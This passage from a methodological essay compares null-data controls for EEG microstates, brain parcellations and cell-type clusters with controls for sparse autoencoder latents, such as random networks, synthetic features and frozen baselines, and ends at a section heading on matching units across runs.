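Failing to meet some of these demands counts more against a unit than failing to meet others. A unit that does not reappear when the same procedure is repeated is doubtful as a kind on every account, and usually as a tool as well. A pluralist may still accept a unit that changes with the algorithm, but must then say which aim each algorithm serves. A unit without effects can still be a kind by Slater's standard, so if intervening on a unit changes nothing, that refutes the claim that the brain or network uses it, but not the claim that it reliably occurs there.

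## Running the brain methods on data with no units in it

Researchers can test whether a unit is independent of the method by running the method on *null data*, which lack the units in question but keep other properties of the real data. They test SAEs in a similar way, by randomising the network they study.

K-means on a single bell curve is the simplest example. Let the curve have mean 0 and variance 1, so that there is one heap of points and no gap anywhere. With two clusters, the best division cuts the curve at its mean. The upper half has its centre at $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$ and the lower half at $-0.80$. The share of variance that these two centres reproduce is

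$$\left(\sqrt{2/\pi}\right)^2=\frac{2}{\pi}\approx 64\%.$$

With four clusters, the centres lie near ±0.45 and ±1.51 and explain about 88%. In EEG studies, four microstates typically explain 60 to 85%.

The comparison is not quite fair, because a bell curve has one dimension and an EEG map has one per electrode. For a round cloud in $d$ dimensions, two clusters explain only $2/(\pi d)$ of the variance, or about 6% in ten dimensions. But neighbouring electrodes record nearly the same signal, so EEG varies mostly along a few dimensions. The variance explained when there are no real clusters should therefore fall between the value for a bell curve and the value for a round cloud with one dimension per electrode. Estimating it requires null data with the same correlations as the recording.

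### Three kinds of null data

*White noise* is the easiest to make. The analyst draws an independent random number for every electrode at every moment, then filters and clusters the numbers exactly like a real recording. This tests whether the processing alone produces the finding.

*Fourier surrogates* keep much more. The analyst starts with a real recording and writes the signal at each electrode $j$ as a sum of oscillations, with amplitude $A_j(f)$ and phase $\varphi_j(f)$ at frequency $f$. The next step is to draw a random angle $\theta(f)$ for each frequency and add it to the phase at every electrode:

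$$A_j(f)\,e^{i\varphi_j(f)}\;\longrightarrow\;A_j(f)\,e^{i(\varphi_j(f)+\theta(f))}$$

Adding the oscillations back together gives a new recording with the same power at each frequency, because the amplitudes haven't changed. The cross-spectrum, which records how two electrodes $j$ and $k$ vary together at each frequency, is also unchanged, because it depends on the phases only through the difference $\varphi_j(f)-\varphi_k(f)$, and $\theta(f)$ cancels out. The procedure destroys the alignment between different frequencies, which a signal needs to jump abruptly or come in bursts. The hypothesis here is that the recording comes from a *linear, stationary, Gaussian process*, a random process whose fluctuations follow a bell curve and whose rules never change, so it has no separate states to switch between.

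*Vector autoregressive* (VAR) data test nearly the same hypothesis by another route. The analyst fits a model that predicts the map $x_t$ from the $p$ maps before it,

$$x_t=\sum_{l=1}^{p}A_l\,x_{t-l}+\varepsilon_t ,$$

where the matrices $A_l$ stay fixed and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. The analyst then discards the recording and lets the fitted model generate a new one from fresh noise. A Fourier surrogate copies the spectrum of one recording down to its accidents, whereas a VAR model has to reproduce it from a limited set of coefficients. If VAR data yield the same units, those coefficients are enough to explain them.

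### Microstates without states

In 2012, Betzel and colleagues reported that networks of synchronised electrodes in resting EEG switch between states about every 100 milliseconds. Hlinka and Hadrava (2015), in *On the danger of detecting network states in white noise*, rebuilt the analysis and ran it on 100 samples of 20-channel white noise, each representing five seconds of EEG. They filtered the noise into the frequency bands used in the 2012 study, measured the synchronisation between channels at each moment, and clustered the moments with k-means.

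The noise produced "states" lasting tens to hundreds of milliseconds, much like the published ones. Their durations also varied with the frequency band in the same way, longest in the slow theta band and shortest in the fast beta band. This makes sense, since a filter that keeps only slow oscillations makes each moment resemble the next. When Hlinka and Hadrava switched to Fourier surrogates of real EEG, the durations hardly changed, but the states also formed patches in time and space like those in the original study.

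They had to use ordinary k-means because the 2012 paper did not describe its clustering algorithm in enough detail to copy. A larger limitation here is that they clustered patterns of synchronisation rather than voltage maps, so their result does not directly apply to microstates A to D.

In 2023, Hlinka and Nikola Jajcay applied ordinary microstate analysis to a large set of EEG recordings and to Fourier and VAR surrogates made from them. The surrogates gave microstates very similar to those from the recordings. *Microstate in rats' EEG* (Piorecka, Vejmola and colleagues, 2025) describes the two as statistically indistinguishable, and adds that Roberto Pascual-Marqui, whose group introduced the clustering method, has also found that a model of the cross-spectrum captures microstate properties well. So the spectrum of the EEG and the correlations between electrodes seem to be enough to produce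 the usual maps with roughly the usual durations. A brain that drifted continuously through its possible maps, with no switching, would give much the same output.

Piorecka and colleagues mention these findings as a caution about their own result, which comes from a much weaker test. They recorded from 21 electrodes on the cortex of each of 30 rats and found that five maps explained 64.7% of the variance. They then cut each electrode's signal at a random time and swapped the two pieces. Five maps explained 29.6% of the variance in the shuffled data, and the researchers concluded that the microstates were not random.

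However, explained variance does not depend on the order of the maps. If the cuts had fallen at the same time on every electrode, the shuffled recording would have contained almost the same maps in a different order, and the explained variance would barely have changed. The drop must therefore come from breaking the correlations between electrodes, which Fourier surrogates would have kept. It rules out the hypothesis that the electrodes vary independently, which EEG researchers already reject. The durations do not help either, because the paper gives the average as 0.26 seconds in one place and 26.99 milliseconds in another.

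### A result that the surrogates do not match

The best evidence on the other side comes from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of currents in the brain. In *MEG cortical microstates*, Tait and Zhang (2022) scanned 30 people at rest and estimated the activity of 230 regions of cortex. They clustered these estimates instead of the sensor readings and found ten microstates. These lasted 59.86 milliseconds on average, significantly longer than in a stationary Gaussian process with the same spectra, cross-spectra and distribution of values.

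The *Hurst exponent* and the complexity of the label sequence also differed from their values in the stationary process. The Hurst exponent measures long memory. It is 0.5 for a sequence with no long memory and was about 0.68 here. Tait and Zhang take the longer durations to suggest that the activity is non-stationary and that stable microstates exist.

The two studies analysed different signals, so this result may not contradict the 2023 one. The skull blurs voltages, and different sources can produce the same scalp map, so switching that is visible in the cortical estimates could be lost at the scalp. Tait and Zhang also clustered absolute values because the sign of the estimates is ambiguous, and this changes which maps count as the same. Results can also be both "highly similar" and "significantly different", because significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the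 difference. The most reasonable reading is that linear surrogates account for most of what people usually measure in scalp microstates, but not for everything in cortical MEG. Comparing both kinds of recording from the same people with the same surrogates would settle whether the type of signal explains the different results.

It is less clear what this extra structure is. Rejecting a stationary, linear, Gaussian process shows that the statistics change over time or that the process is not linear and Gaussian. Discrete states would produce that result, but so would intermittent drowsiness or an alpha rhythm whose strength varies slowly. Tait and Zhang also found that the next microstate depends on more than the current one, so the sequence is not a simple Markov chain. However, labels made by cutting a smooth Gaussian process into segments generally do not form a Markov chain either. The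 longer durations are better evidence, but they support non-stationarity more strongly than they support microstates.

Tait and Zhang checked that their method can find states when they exist. They simulated recordings that switched between four or ten known patterns, with noise as strong as the signal, and the clustering recovered the patterns accurately. If the method had failed this check, a failure to beat a null would not be evidence that the data lack states.

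### Microstates from a head with no brain

Null data can also be physical. Besides the four standard maps, several EEG microstate studies report a fifth, positive on one side of the head and negative on the other, with a straight boundary running from the nose to the back of the head. Some of these studies interpret it as physiological. Jordánek, Lamoš and Mareček, in *Vertical topography in EEG microstates*, recorded 77 people in a shielded cabin and in an MRI scanner. The vertical map appeared in 92% of them in the scanner and 53% in the cabin. In the scanner, it took up more of the recording in people who moved their heads more.

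They then put the electrode cap on a *phantom*, a sphere filled with salt solution and covered in wet fabric to imitate skin. Inside the scanner, six microstate maps explained 96.8% of the phantom's signal, and the largest was vertical. Six maps explained only 85.8% of the signal from people in the same scanner.

The team kept recording while technicians ran the magnet down to zero for a planned upgrade. The variance that the vertical map explained fell with the magnetic field, to below 10%, and jumped whenever a technician touched the machine. Without spatial smoothing, the line down the middle became a zigzag that followed the split between the cap's left and right wire bundles. Jordánek and colleagues conclude that the map mostly comes from small movements of the cap and its wires, which the magnetic field turns into voltages.

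The cabin recordings leave some doubt. The phantom gave no vertical map there, but about half the people did. Movement may explain this too, since the people could move and the phantom couldn't, but Jordánek and colleagues do not rule out that some brain activity looks similar.

The same recordings show that the standard maps, A to D, do not come from the equipment. In the cabin, four of the six human maps closely matched A to D, while 99% of the phantom's signal resembled none of its own cluster maps well enough to receive a label. Surrogates could not have ruled out the equipment as the source. They could not have exposed the vertical map either, because a Fourier surrogate of a contaminated recording copies the contamination. The vertical map is a different kind of mistake from the states in white noise, because the clustering found a pattern that was present in the data but did not come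 from the brain.

### Parcels that beat random parcels

The usual measure of a parcellation's quality is homogeneity, the average correlation between the fingerprints of locations in the same parcel. Random parcels score well if each is in one piece, because activity varies smoothly over the cortex and nearby locations are similar wherever the borders are drawn. Zhi, King and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating brain parcellations using the distance‐controlled boundary coefficient*, measured distances in a random honeycomb of 162 parcels. Two locations in the same parcel were 14.5 mm apart on average, and two in neighbouring parcels were 25.5 mm apart. Comparing correlations within and between parcels therefore largely compares short distances with long ones. Smaller parcels also have higher homogeneity, so adding borders can improve any map's score.

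One correction is to compare a parcellation with rotated copies of itself. The analyst inflates the cortex into a sphere, turns the whole map by a random angle and computes the homogeneity again. The parcels keep their sizes, shapes and relative positions, and lose only their relation to the brain underneath. After many rotations, the score is

$$z=\frac{H_{\text{true}}-\operatorname{mean}(H_{\text{rotated}})}{\operatorname{sd}(H_{\text{rotated}})} .$$

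Arslan, Ktena and colleagues (2017), in *Human Brain Mapping*, rotated many parcellations 1,000 times each and scored them on resting scans of 100 people. Three atlases based on the folds of the cortex (AAL, Destrieux and Desikan) and three maps that use connectivity (Fan, Gordon and Shen) did no better than their rotated copies. The maps of Yeo, Power and Baldassano did well, although Baldassano's may have had an advantage because it was derived from 500 people who could include some of the 100.

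Gordon's map failed, which is surprising because Gordon's group introduced the rotation test and their parcels had passed it easily. But the two tests differed. As *Functional parcellation of the neonatal brain* explains, Gordon's version measures homogeneity as the share of variance that a parcel's first principal component accounts for, while Arslan and colleagues averaged the correlations between pairs of locations. Arslan's group also enlarged Gordon's parcels to fill the gaps between them. These gaps lie along the borders, where fingerprints change fastest, so filling them probably made the parcels less uniform.

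Zhi and colleagues correct for distance directly. Their *distance-controlled boundary coefficient* (DCBC) sorts pairs of locations into bins by the distance between them, in steps of 1 mm up to 35 mm. In each bin $i$ it takes the average correlation of pairs inside one parcel, subtracts that of pairs on opposite sides of a border, and then averages over the bins:

$$\mathrm{DCBC}=\sum_i w_i\left(\bar r_i^{\,\text{within}}-\bar r_i^{\,\text{between}}\right),\qquad w_i\propto\frac{n_{w,i}\,n_{b,i}}{n_{w,i}+n_{b,i}}$$

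Here $n_{w,i}$ and $n_{b,i}$ are the numbers of pairs of each type, so bins with many pairs of both types count most. Random borders should score zero, however many parcels there are. On smooth simulated maps with no borders, about 1,000 random parcels produced a difference in correlation of 0.544 without bins and 0.009 with bins of 2.5 mm.

Zhi and colleagues then scored 15 published parcellations on scans of 24 people, who each spent over five hours doing a wide range of tasks. The table shows some of the scores next to the results of the rotation test.

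| Parcellation | Based on | DCBC on task scans (Zhi and colleagues) | More homogeneous than rotated copies? (Arslan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Resting activity | 0.133 | Yes |
| Yeo, 17 networks | Resting activity | 0.102 | Yes |
| Gordon | Resting activity | 0.088 | No |
| Fan | Anatomy and connectivity | 0.028 | No |
| Destrieux | Folds | 0.011 | No |
| AAL | Folds | −0.007 | No |
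| Desikan | Folds | −0.022 | No |

A score of 0.133 means that the correlation between two locations inside one of Power's parcels is about 0.13 higher than between two equally distant locations with a border between them. The difference is modest but consistent, and close to the most that a single map can achieve for everyone. Borders that Zhi and colleagues derived from the task scans of 23 people and tested on the 24th did about as well as Power's. The well-known map by Matthew Glasser and colleagues, which combines several types of scan, scored 0.048.

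The Desikan atlas has a negative score because it puts a border along the deep fold between the area that moves the hand and the area that receives sensation from it, although these two areas are active together. Maps of activity tend to put both hand areas in one parcel and the foot areas in another. The atlas may still be a good map of anatomy, and it would probably score better on anatomical data.

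Schaefer's parcellation, which comes in ten sizes, scored best at about 200 parcels. Its score then declined, and at 1,000 parcels it did not differ significantly from chance. Its homogeneity rose with the number of parcels, but this also happens with random parcellations. At least for tasks, then, most of the extra borders in the finest version don't mark anything that people in a group share.

The positive DCBC scores on new tasks show that the best maps follow real differences in how fast function changes across the cortex. Zhi and colleagues go further, arguing that no parcellation would score above zero if function varied only in smooth gradients, so functional borders must exist. That is a little too strong. Suppose function changed steadily from front to back and not at all from side to side, and the parcels were long strips running from side to side. At any given distance, pairs of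 points within a strip would lie mostly side by side and correlate strongly, while pairs across a border would lie mostly one behind the other and correlate less. The DCBC would then be positive even though function had no sharp borders. Finding out whether the changes are abrupt requires tests designed for gradual transitions.

### Significance tests for clusters of cells

Biologists usually support the claim that a cell type is new by listing genes that its members express more or less than other cells do, with a p-value for each gene. But the clustering algorithm already used those genes to form the clusters, so the test is circular.

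When k-means splits 100 cells from a single population in two, using one gene whose expression follows a bell curve, the average expression in the two halves differs by about 1.6 standard deviations. A t-test then gives a difference of about 13 standard errors, with a p-value below $10^{-20}$. This result is misleading because the test is valid only for groups chosen in advance, and k-means chose these groups from the same expression data.

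Clustering half of the cells and testing the other half doesn't solve the problem, because the analyst can only assign the second half to clusters by looking at the same genes that are being tested. It is better to split the transcripts. The analyst assigns each transcript in a cell to one of two tables by coin toss, clusters the cells with the first table, and tests the genes with the second. If the counting noise follows a Poisson distribution, the noise in one table is independent of the noise in the other, so clusters that consist of noise will fail the test. Real but continuous variation will still pass, because cells at the two ends of a gradient do differ.

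To test whether two neighbouring clusters are two populations or one, the analyst fits a null model of a single population to the cells of both. The model is one bell-shaped distribution that keeps the correlations between genes, usually fitted after a transformation that suits counts. The analyst then simulates many datasets from the model, divides each in two with the algorithm used on the real cells, and records how well the halves separate. Using the same algorithm on the simulated data means the comparison is no longer circular. If the real clusters separate no better than most of the simulated ones, the analyst merges them.

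In 2023 Isabella Grabski, Kelly Street and Rafael Irizarry built a test of this kind into the clustering, checking every split from the top of the hierarchy down. They applied it to published atlases of the human lung and the mouse cerebellum and found that the original analyses had, in several cases, split one population into multiple types. The types that other experiments had confirmed remained separate.

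The mouse brain atlas's merging rule is stricter than a single t-test because it requires two clusters to differ in at least eight genes. But Yao and colleagues' program scored those genes on the same cells it had just clustered, and genes often rise and fall together. If fifty genes increase along one gradient, cutting the gradient in half produces fifty differences at once. The rule therefore protects well against noise in a few genes but poorly against a shared gradient. We can't infer from the lung and cerebellum how many of the 5,322 clusters would merge, because that depends on how well a single bell-shaped population describes cells of one type. If real types are lopsided, the test will keep some divisions it should remove.

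### When real units match the null

Hlinka and Hadrava write that their white noise does not disprove the existence of brain states. For example, a signal that is always either +1 or −1, and flips at random moments at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, has two real states. The correlation between its values at two moments $\tau$ seconds apart is $e^{-2\lambda\tau}$. A Gaussian process with no states can have exactly the same correlation at every $\tau$, so the two signals have the same spectrum. An analyst who compared only their spectra would conclude that the states were unnecessary.

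Switching is not needed to explain the spectrum. But k-means with two clusters can distinguish the two signals, because it explains 100% of the variance of the flipping signal and 64% of the variance of the smooth one. Similarly, the surrogate studies show that the standard maps, their durations and their explained variance can arise without the brain switching between states. To show that the brain does switch, researchers would have to find a statistic on which real scalp EEG and its surrogates differ, and then show that switching, rather than a slow drift in alertness, causes the difference.

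## Control tests for features learned by sparse autoencoders

Neuroscientists use surrogate data as a control because they can't erase what a brain has learned. Researchers who study artificial networks can erase everything a network has learned, train an SAE on the resulting activations, and check whether the latents look worse than those from the trained network. If they don't, the quality of the trained network's latents is not evidence that it learned the corresponding features.

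Two other controls test the SAE rather than the network. In one, researchers make synthetic activations from features they chose and check whether the SAE finds those features. In the other, they keep the real network but fix part of the SAE at random values, which shows how well the SAE can score without learning that part.

### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

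- The model as it was before training began.
- A re-randomised model, in which they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. This keeps the overall scale of the weights, which can change a great deal during training.
- The same, except that the model kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token (a word or part of a word) at the input.
- The trained model with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding each time a token appeared, so that the input carried no information about the text.

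Tens of thousands of latents are too many to interpret by hand, so Heap and colleagues used *automatic interpretability* scoring. One language model receives the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short explanation, such as "words for measurements". A language model acting as judge then uses the explanation to predict where the latent is active. In the *detection* version, it picks out the passages that contain activating tokens. In the *fuzzing* version, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the latent. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

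In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the version given noise as input scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar. The randomised versions did worse in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Trenton Bricken and colleagues that the scores do separate trained from random networks with a single layer. The scores are also insensitive to SAE quality. An SAE with only four active latents and twice as many latents as dimensions reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard version, but its latents scored about the same.

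A random network can do this well because it still passes on its input. The SAEs take their input from the *residual stream*, which starts as the current token's embedding and has each layer's output added to it. Random layers add noise, but a token's embedding is the same every time it appears, so an SAE can still recover it. For example, one latent in an untrained network was active on the word "trainers" and another on "papers", and such latents are very easy to explain.

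The argument also covers structure beyond single words. Suppose the input is a sum of sparse features, $x=Dz+\varepsilon$, where $z$ lists the feature values, the columns of $D$ are their directions, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A random matrix $W$ turns this into

$$Wx=(WD)\,z+W\varepsilon ,$$

which is again a sum of the same sparse features, in new directions. Heap and colleagues also passed data through small random networks with a nonlinear layer, and the outputs were sometimes easier to describe sparsely than the inputs. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or also create it.

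One can therefore reply that the SAEs worked correctly, since the activations do encode the identity of the word and a latent that tracks it describes them accurately. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter reports that other interpretability researchers accept the results but attribute them partly to the scoring method. The commenter is not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

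This reply is probably right, but it gives up the claim that matters most to people who use SAEs, which is that latents show what a model has learned. A latent that would also appear in an untrained model doesn't show this. Such a latent resembles the vertical microstate map, a real pattern in the EEG recording that came mostly from the cap and its wires.

Not all latents are like this. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

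$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token $t$, within the passages that activate it most. A latent that responds to one word has an entropy of zero. In randomised networks, the entropy was low and the latents did not become more varied in later layers. In trained networks it rose with depth. Only trained networks had latents that were active on many different tokens and that the judge could still predict from a short explanation. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, since a latent that fires at random also has high entropy, but the combination of high entropy and a good explanation is hard to get from word identity alone.

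*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reports another difference. It compares two SAEs that the non-profit research group EleutherAI trained by the same recipe, one on the small model SmolLM2-135M and one on a randomly initialised copy. A measure of how unevenly the learned directions share the space stayed within 0.7% of its floor in the random copy, and was higher in the trained model at all ten layers tested. This is only one pair of models, and uneven geometry doesn't show that any particular latent is a feature. But together the two studies suggest that SAEs pick up something the network learned in training, and that the usual scores don't measure it.

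### Synthetic data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether SAEs find the right features when there are right features to find. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them, with random strengths. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so the settings matched the truth. To measure recovery, they took the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest latent,

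$$\max_j \cos(f_i,d_j),$$

which is 1 when some latent points in exactly the right direction.

The four architectures differ in how they keep most latents at zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents for each activation. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch, so some activations get more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, in which the first few latents must reconstruct the data both on their own and together with the rest.

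When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK's success shows that the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues think its strict limit on active latents left less room for alternative solutions.

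67% isn't much of an achievement here, because a dictionary chosen without looking at the data would do almost as well. Suppose the dictionary consists of the 100 coordinate axes and their negatives, and each activation is described by its 20 largest coordinates, ignoring sign. The coordinates of these activations roughly follow a bell curve, and the largest fifth of values from a bell curve, again ignoring sign, carry about 65% of the sum of squares.

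In the second, more realistic test, some features were active on one activation in 16 and others on one in 300,000. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones. In this setup, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE that finds only common features may therefore describe a typical activation reasonably well, but it will miss the rare features, which a safety researcher may care about most.

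In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features are correlated and form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real networks also have more features than any SAE has latents. Each latent was scored on how well it detects its best-matching feature, using F1, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while linear probes reached 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs didn't fully extract.

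A fifth architecture, Matching Pursuit, chooses its latents one at a time, each based on what the previous ones left unexplained. It explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose even though its recovery got worse.

The two groups disagree about which architecture recovers features best. Matryoshka did best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, but Korznikov and colleagues ran four architectures on the same benchmark and found that TopK did best and Matryoshka worst. The groups used different training settings and somewhat different measures of recovery, which may explain the conflict. If so, a researcher who trains one SAE on a real model has little idea how much it has recovered.

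Both groups built their synthetic activations as sums of fixed directions, but these tests cannot show whether real networks store information this way. If a real network stores information differently, an SAE that passes the tests could still fail on that network.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used real activations from layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, which have 2,304 dimensions. They trained an ordinary SAE and three restricted versions on the same data, each with 73,728 latents.

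The *frozen decoder* fixes every latent's direction at a random value. The encoder, with about 170 million weights, can still learn when to use each direction and how strongly. The *frozen encoder* keeps the random weights that determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the directions that the latents write. The *soft-frozen decoder* lets the directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, while the encoder trains freely. Korznikov and colleagues chose this version because the directions in an ordinary SAE stayed close to their starting points early in training, even after reconstruction had nearly stopped improving.

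They then compared the versions on the usual tests. For automatic interpretability, they scored 200 latents by how accurately a judge could separate 50 activating passages from 50 others. For sparse probing, they looked for the single latent that best separates passages with a given property, such as a language or a profession, from passages without it. For causal editing, they replaced the values of some latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan while still giving its language as French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others unchanged.

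The best random baseline on each test scored close to the trained BatchTopK SAE. The soft-frozen decoder was the best baseline for interpretability (0.87 against the SAE's 0.90) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), and the frozen decoder was the best for sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72).

| Version (BatchTopK, about 160 active latents) | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
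|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. If $r$ is a latent's random starting direction, the rule allows any direction of the form

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u ,$$

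where $u$ is a direction at right angles to $r$ that training can choose freely. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a latent has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature. That is correct, but it can reach about 0.6 with nearly any feature, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So the soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal about the network. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered its causal editing score only from 0.728 to 0.681, but even then a latent can reach a similarity of about 0.31 with a feature.

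The fully frozen versions are the better controls, and on causal editing they did clearly worse than the trained SAE. The gap is larger than it looks because an edit that changes nothing should still score around 0.5, since it leaves all the other facts alone. One frozen baseline on Meta's Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and probed at exactly chance, but its editing score was still 0.485. If the floor is similar in Gemma, the frozen decoder achieved less than a third of the trained SAE's gain over that floor. The trained SAEs on Llama, and on a later layer of Gemma, scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the close results there provide very little evidence about random directions.

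In sparse probing, a single latent from the frozen decoder did nearly as well as one from the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues argue convincingly that this is because, with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a few will match almost any property by chance. Training helped more when the probe could use five latents.

Across the models and layers tested, fully trained SAEs significantly outperformed the restricted versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The claim that random baselines match trained SAEs is therefore too strong. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and the results support that criticism well.

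Later work also suggests that a random baseline can score close to a trained SAE without being nearly as good, because the tests are insensitive. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the metrics in SAEBench, the standard set of tests. On the same layer of Gemma, scores from repeating the one-latent probing test on a single SAE varied so much that two single-run scores must differ by about 0.035 to be distinguishable. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder was 0.029, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs. On synthetic data, probing with 16 latents was over 99% accurate for almost every trained SAE, even though their similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Another metric, which measures how well an SAE can remove a misleading association from a classifier, gave a dictionary of the true features a lower score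 than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

A more demanding task can separate trained SAEs from random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used latents to match entries across different collections, including biomedical vocabularies and libraries of formal mathematics. It set its failure criteria in advance and compared a trained SAE with a random encoder of the same width and nearly the same average number of active latents. The measure was mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher on the biomedical tasks. The random encoder was a fairly weak baseline, because 11% of its latents never became active on the sample used to calibrate it, but the learned latents clearly contributed to the matching.

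### An artifact that researchers found and fixed

Controls are most useful when they show where an artifact comes from. The best example concerns *crosscoders*, which are SAEs trained on two models at once. Developers usually make a chat model by training a base model further, and they want to know what the extra training adds. A crosscoder gives each latent $j$ one activation $f_j$ but two directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, which it uses to reconstruct the activations of the base and chat models respectively. If the base direction has length zero, the latent appears to exist only in the chat model. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who introduced the method in 2024, found such latents, which seemed to represent concepts that chat training had created.

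Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced many of them to the sparsity penalty,

$$\lambda\sum_j f_j\bigl(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\bigr).$$

The penalty can go wrong in two ways. In *complete shrinkage*, it erases a concept that is weak in the base model. Suppose the concept has strength $c$ there, and the crosscoder rebuilds it with strength $s$. Considering this latent alone, training minimises $(c-s)^2+\lambda s$, and the solution is

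$$s=\max\bigl(0,\;c-\lambda/2\bigr).$$

Any concept weaker than $\lambda/2$ therefore gets a base direction of length zero, although the base model contains it.

In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder uses separate latents for a concept the two models share, one for the chat model and one or more for the base model. The penalty adds the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors for the two models, so it is the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones.

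To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues took each chat-only latent and asked how much of it they could find in the base model. They calculated the multiple $\beta$ of the latent's chat direction that best fits the base activations,

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\rVert^2 ,$$

and divided it by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to chat, and a ratio near 1 that both models have it equally. They then repeated the calculation on two parts of the base activations. If the concept turns up in the part that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, shrinkage has erased it. If it turns up in the part that the crosscoder did rebuild, other latents are already representing it.

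The original crosscoder for Gemma-2-2B had 3,176 latents labelled chat-only, and most failed this test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length and limits how many latents can be active, so representing one concept twice wastes a slot. This crosscoder had fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed.

They checked this by adding latents to the base model's activations, running the rest of the chat model on the result, and measuring how far its predictions were from the real chat model's. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents that looked most specific to chat closed 50% of this gap over the first nine words or word parts of a reply, and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, how chat-specific a latent looked did not predict its effect, but the ratio test did, so some of those latents were genuine too.

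Both crosscoders closed the same share of the gap when Minder and colleagues used all the latents. The artifact affected what individual latents seemed to be, so a measure of overall fit would not have detected it. The latents that survived respond to false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of harmful request. Even these may not represent new concepts, because a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an existing one that the model now uses in different contexts.

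### What a reported latent should beat

The right control depends on the claim. If the claim is that a latent shows something the network learned, the latent should outperform those from a re-randomised copy of that network. It should also do something a list of words could not, since so many latents in random networks just detect words. If the claim is that the SAE found the right direction, the SAE should be compared with frozen baselines. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three versions of these baselines on the same data, using several seeds, and examining the gap separately for each metric. The fully frozen versions should get the most weight, and every score needs a known floor. If the claim is about a difference between two models, the researcher should look for the latent in the model that supposedly lacks it.

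The comparison should also account for selection. Most papers illustrate an SAE with a few latents picked from thousands because they looked convincing, so it isn't fair to compare these with the average latent of a random baseline. The frozen encoder's latents respond to random patterns, yet about 30% of them had interpretability scores above 0.7. A hand-picked latent should therefore be more convincing than the best latents that the same search would find in the control.

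## Repeating the analysis with new seeds, people and brains

A unit can pass every control and still be an accident of one training run or one group of volunteers. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis and seeing whether the same unit reappears. They need a rule for matching units between runs, because most algorithms return units in an arbitrary order. For example, latent 500 of one SAE has no particular connection with latent 500 of another.

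### Matching two sets of units

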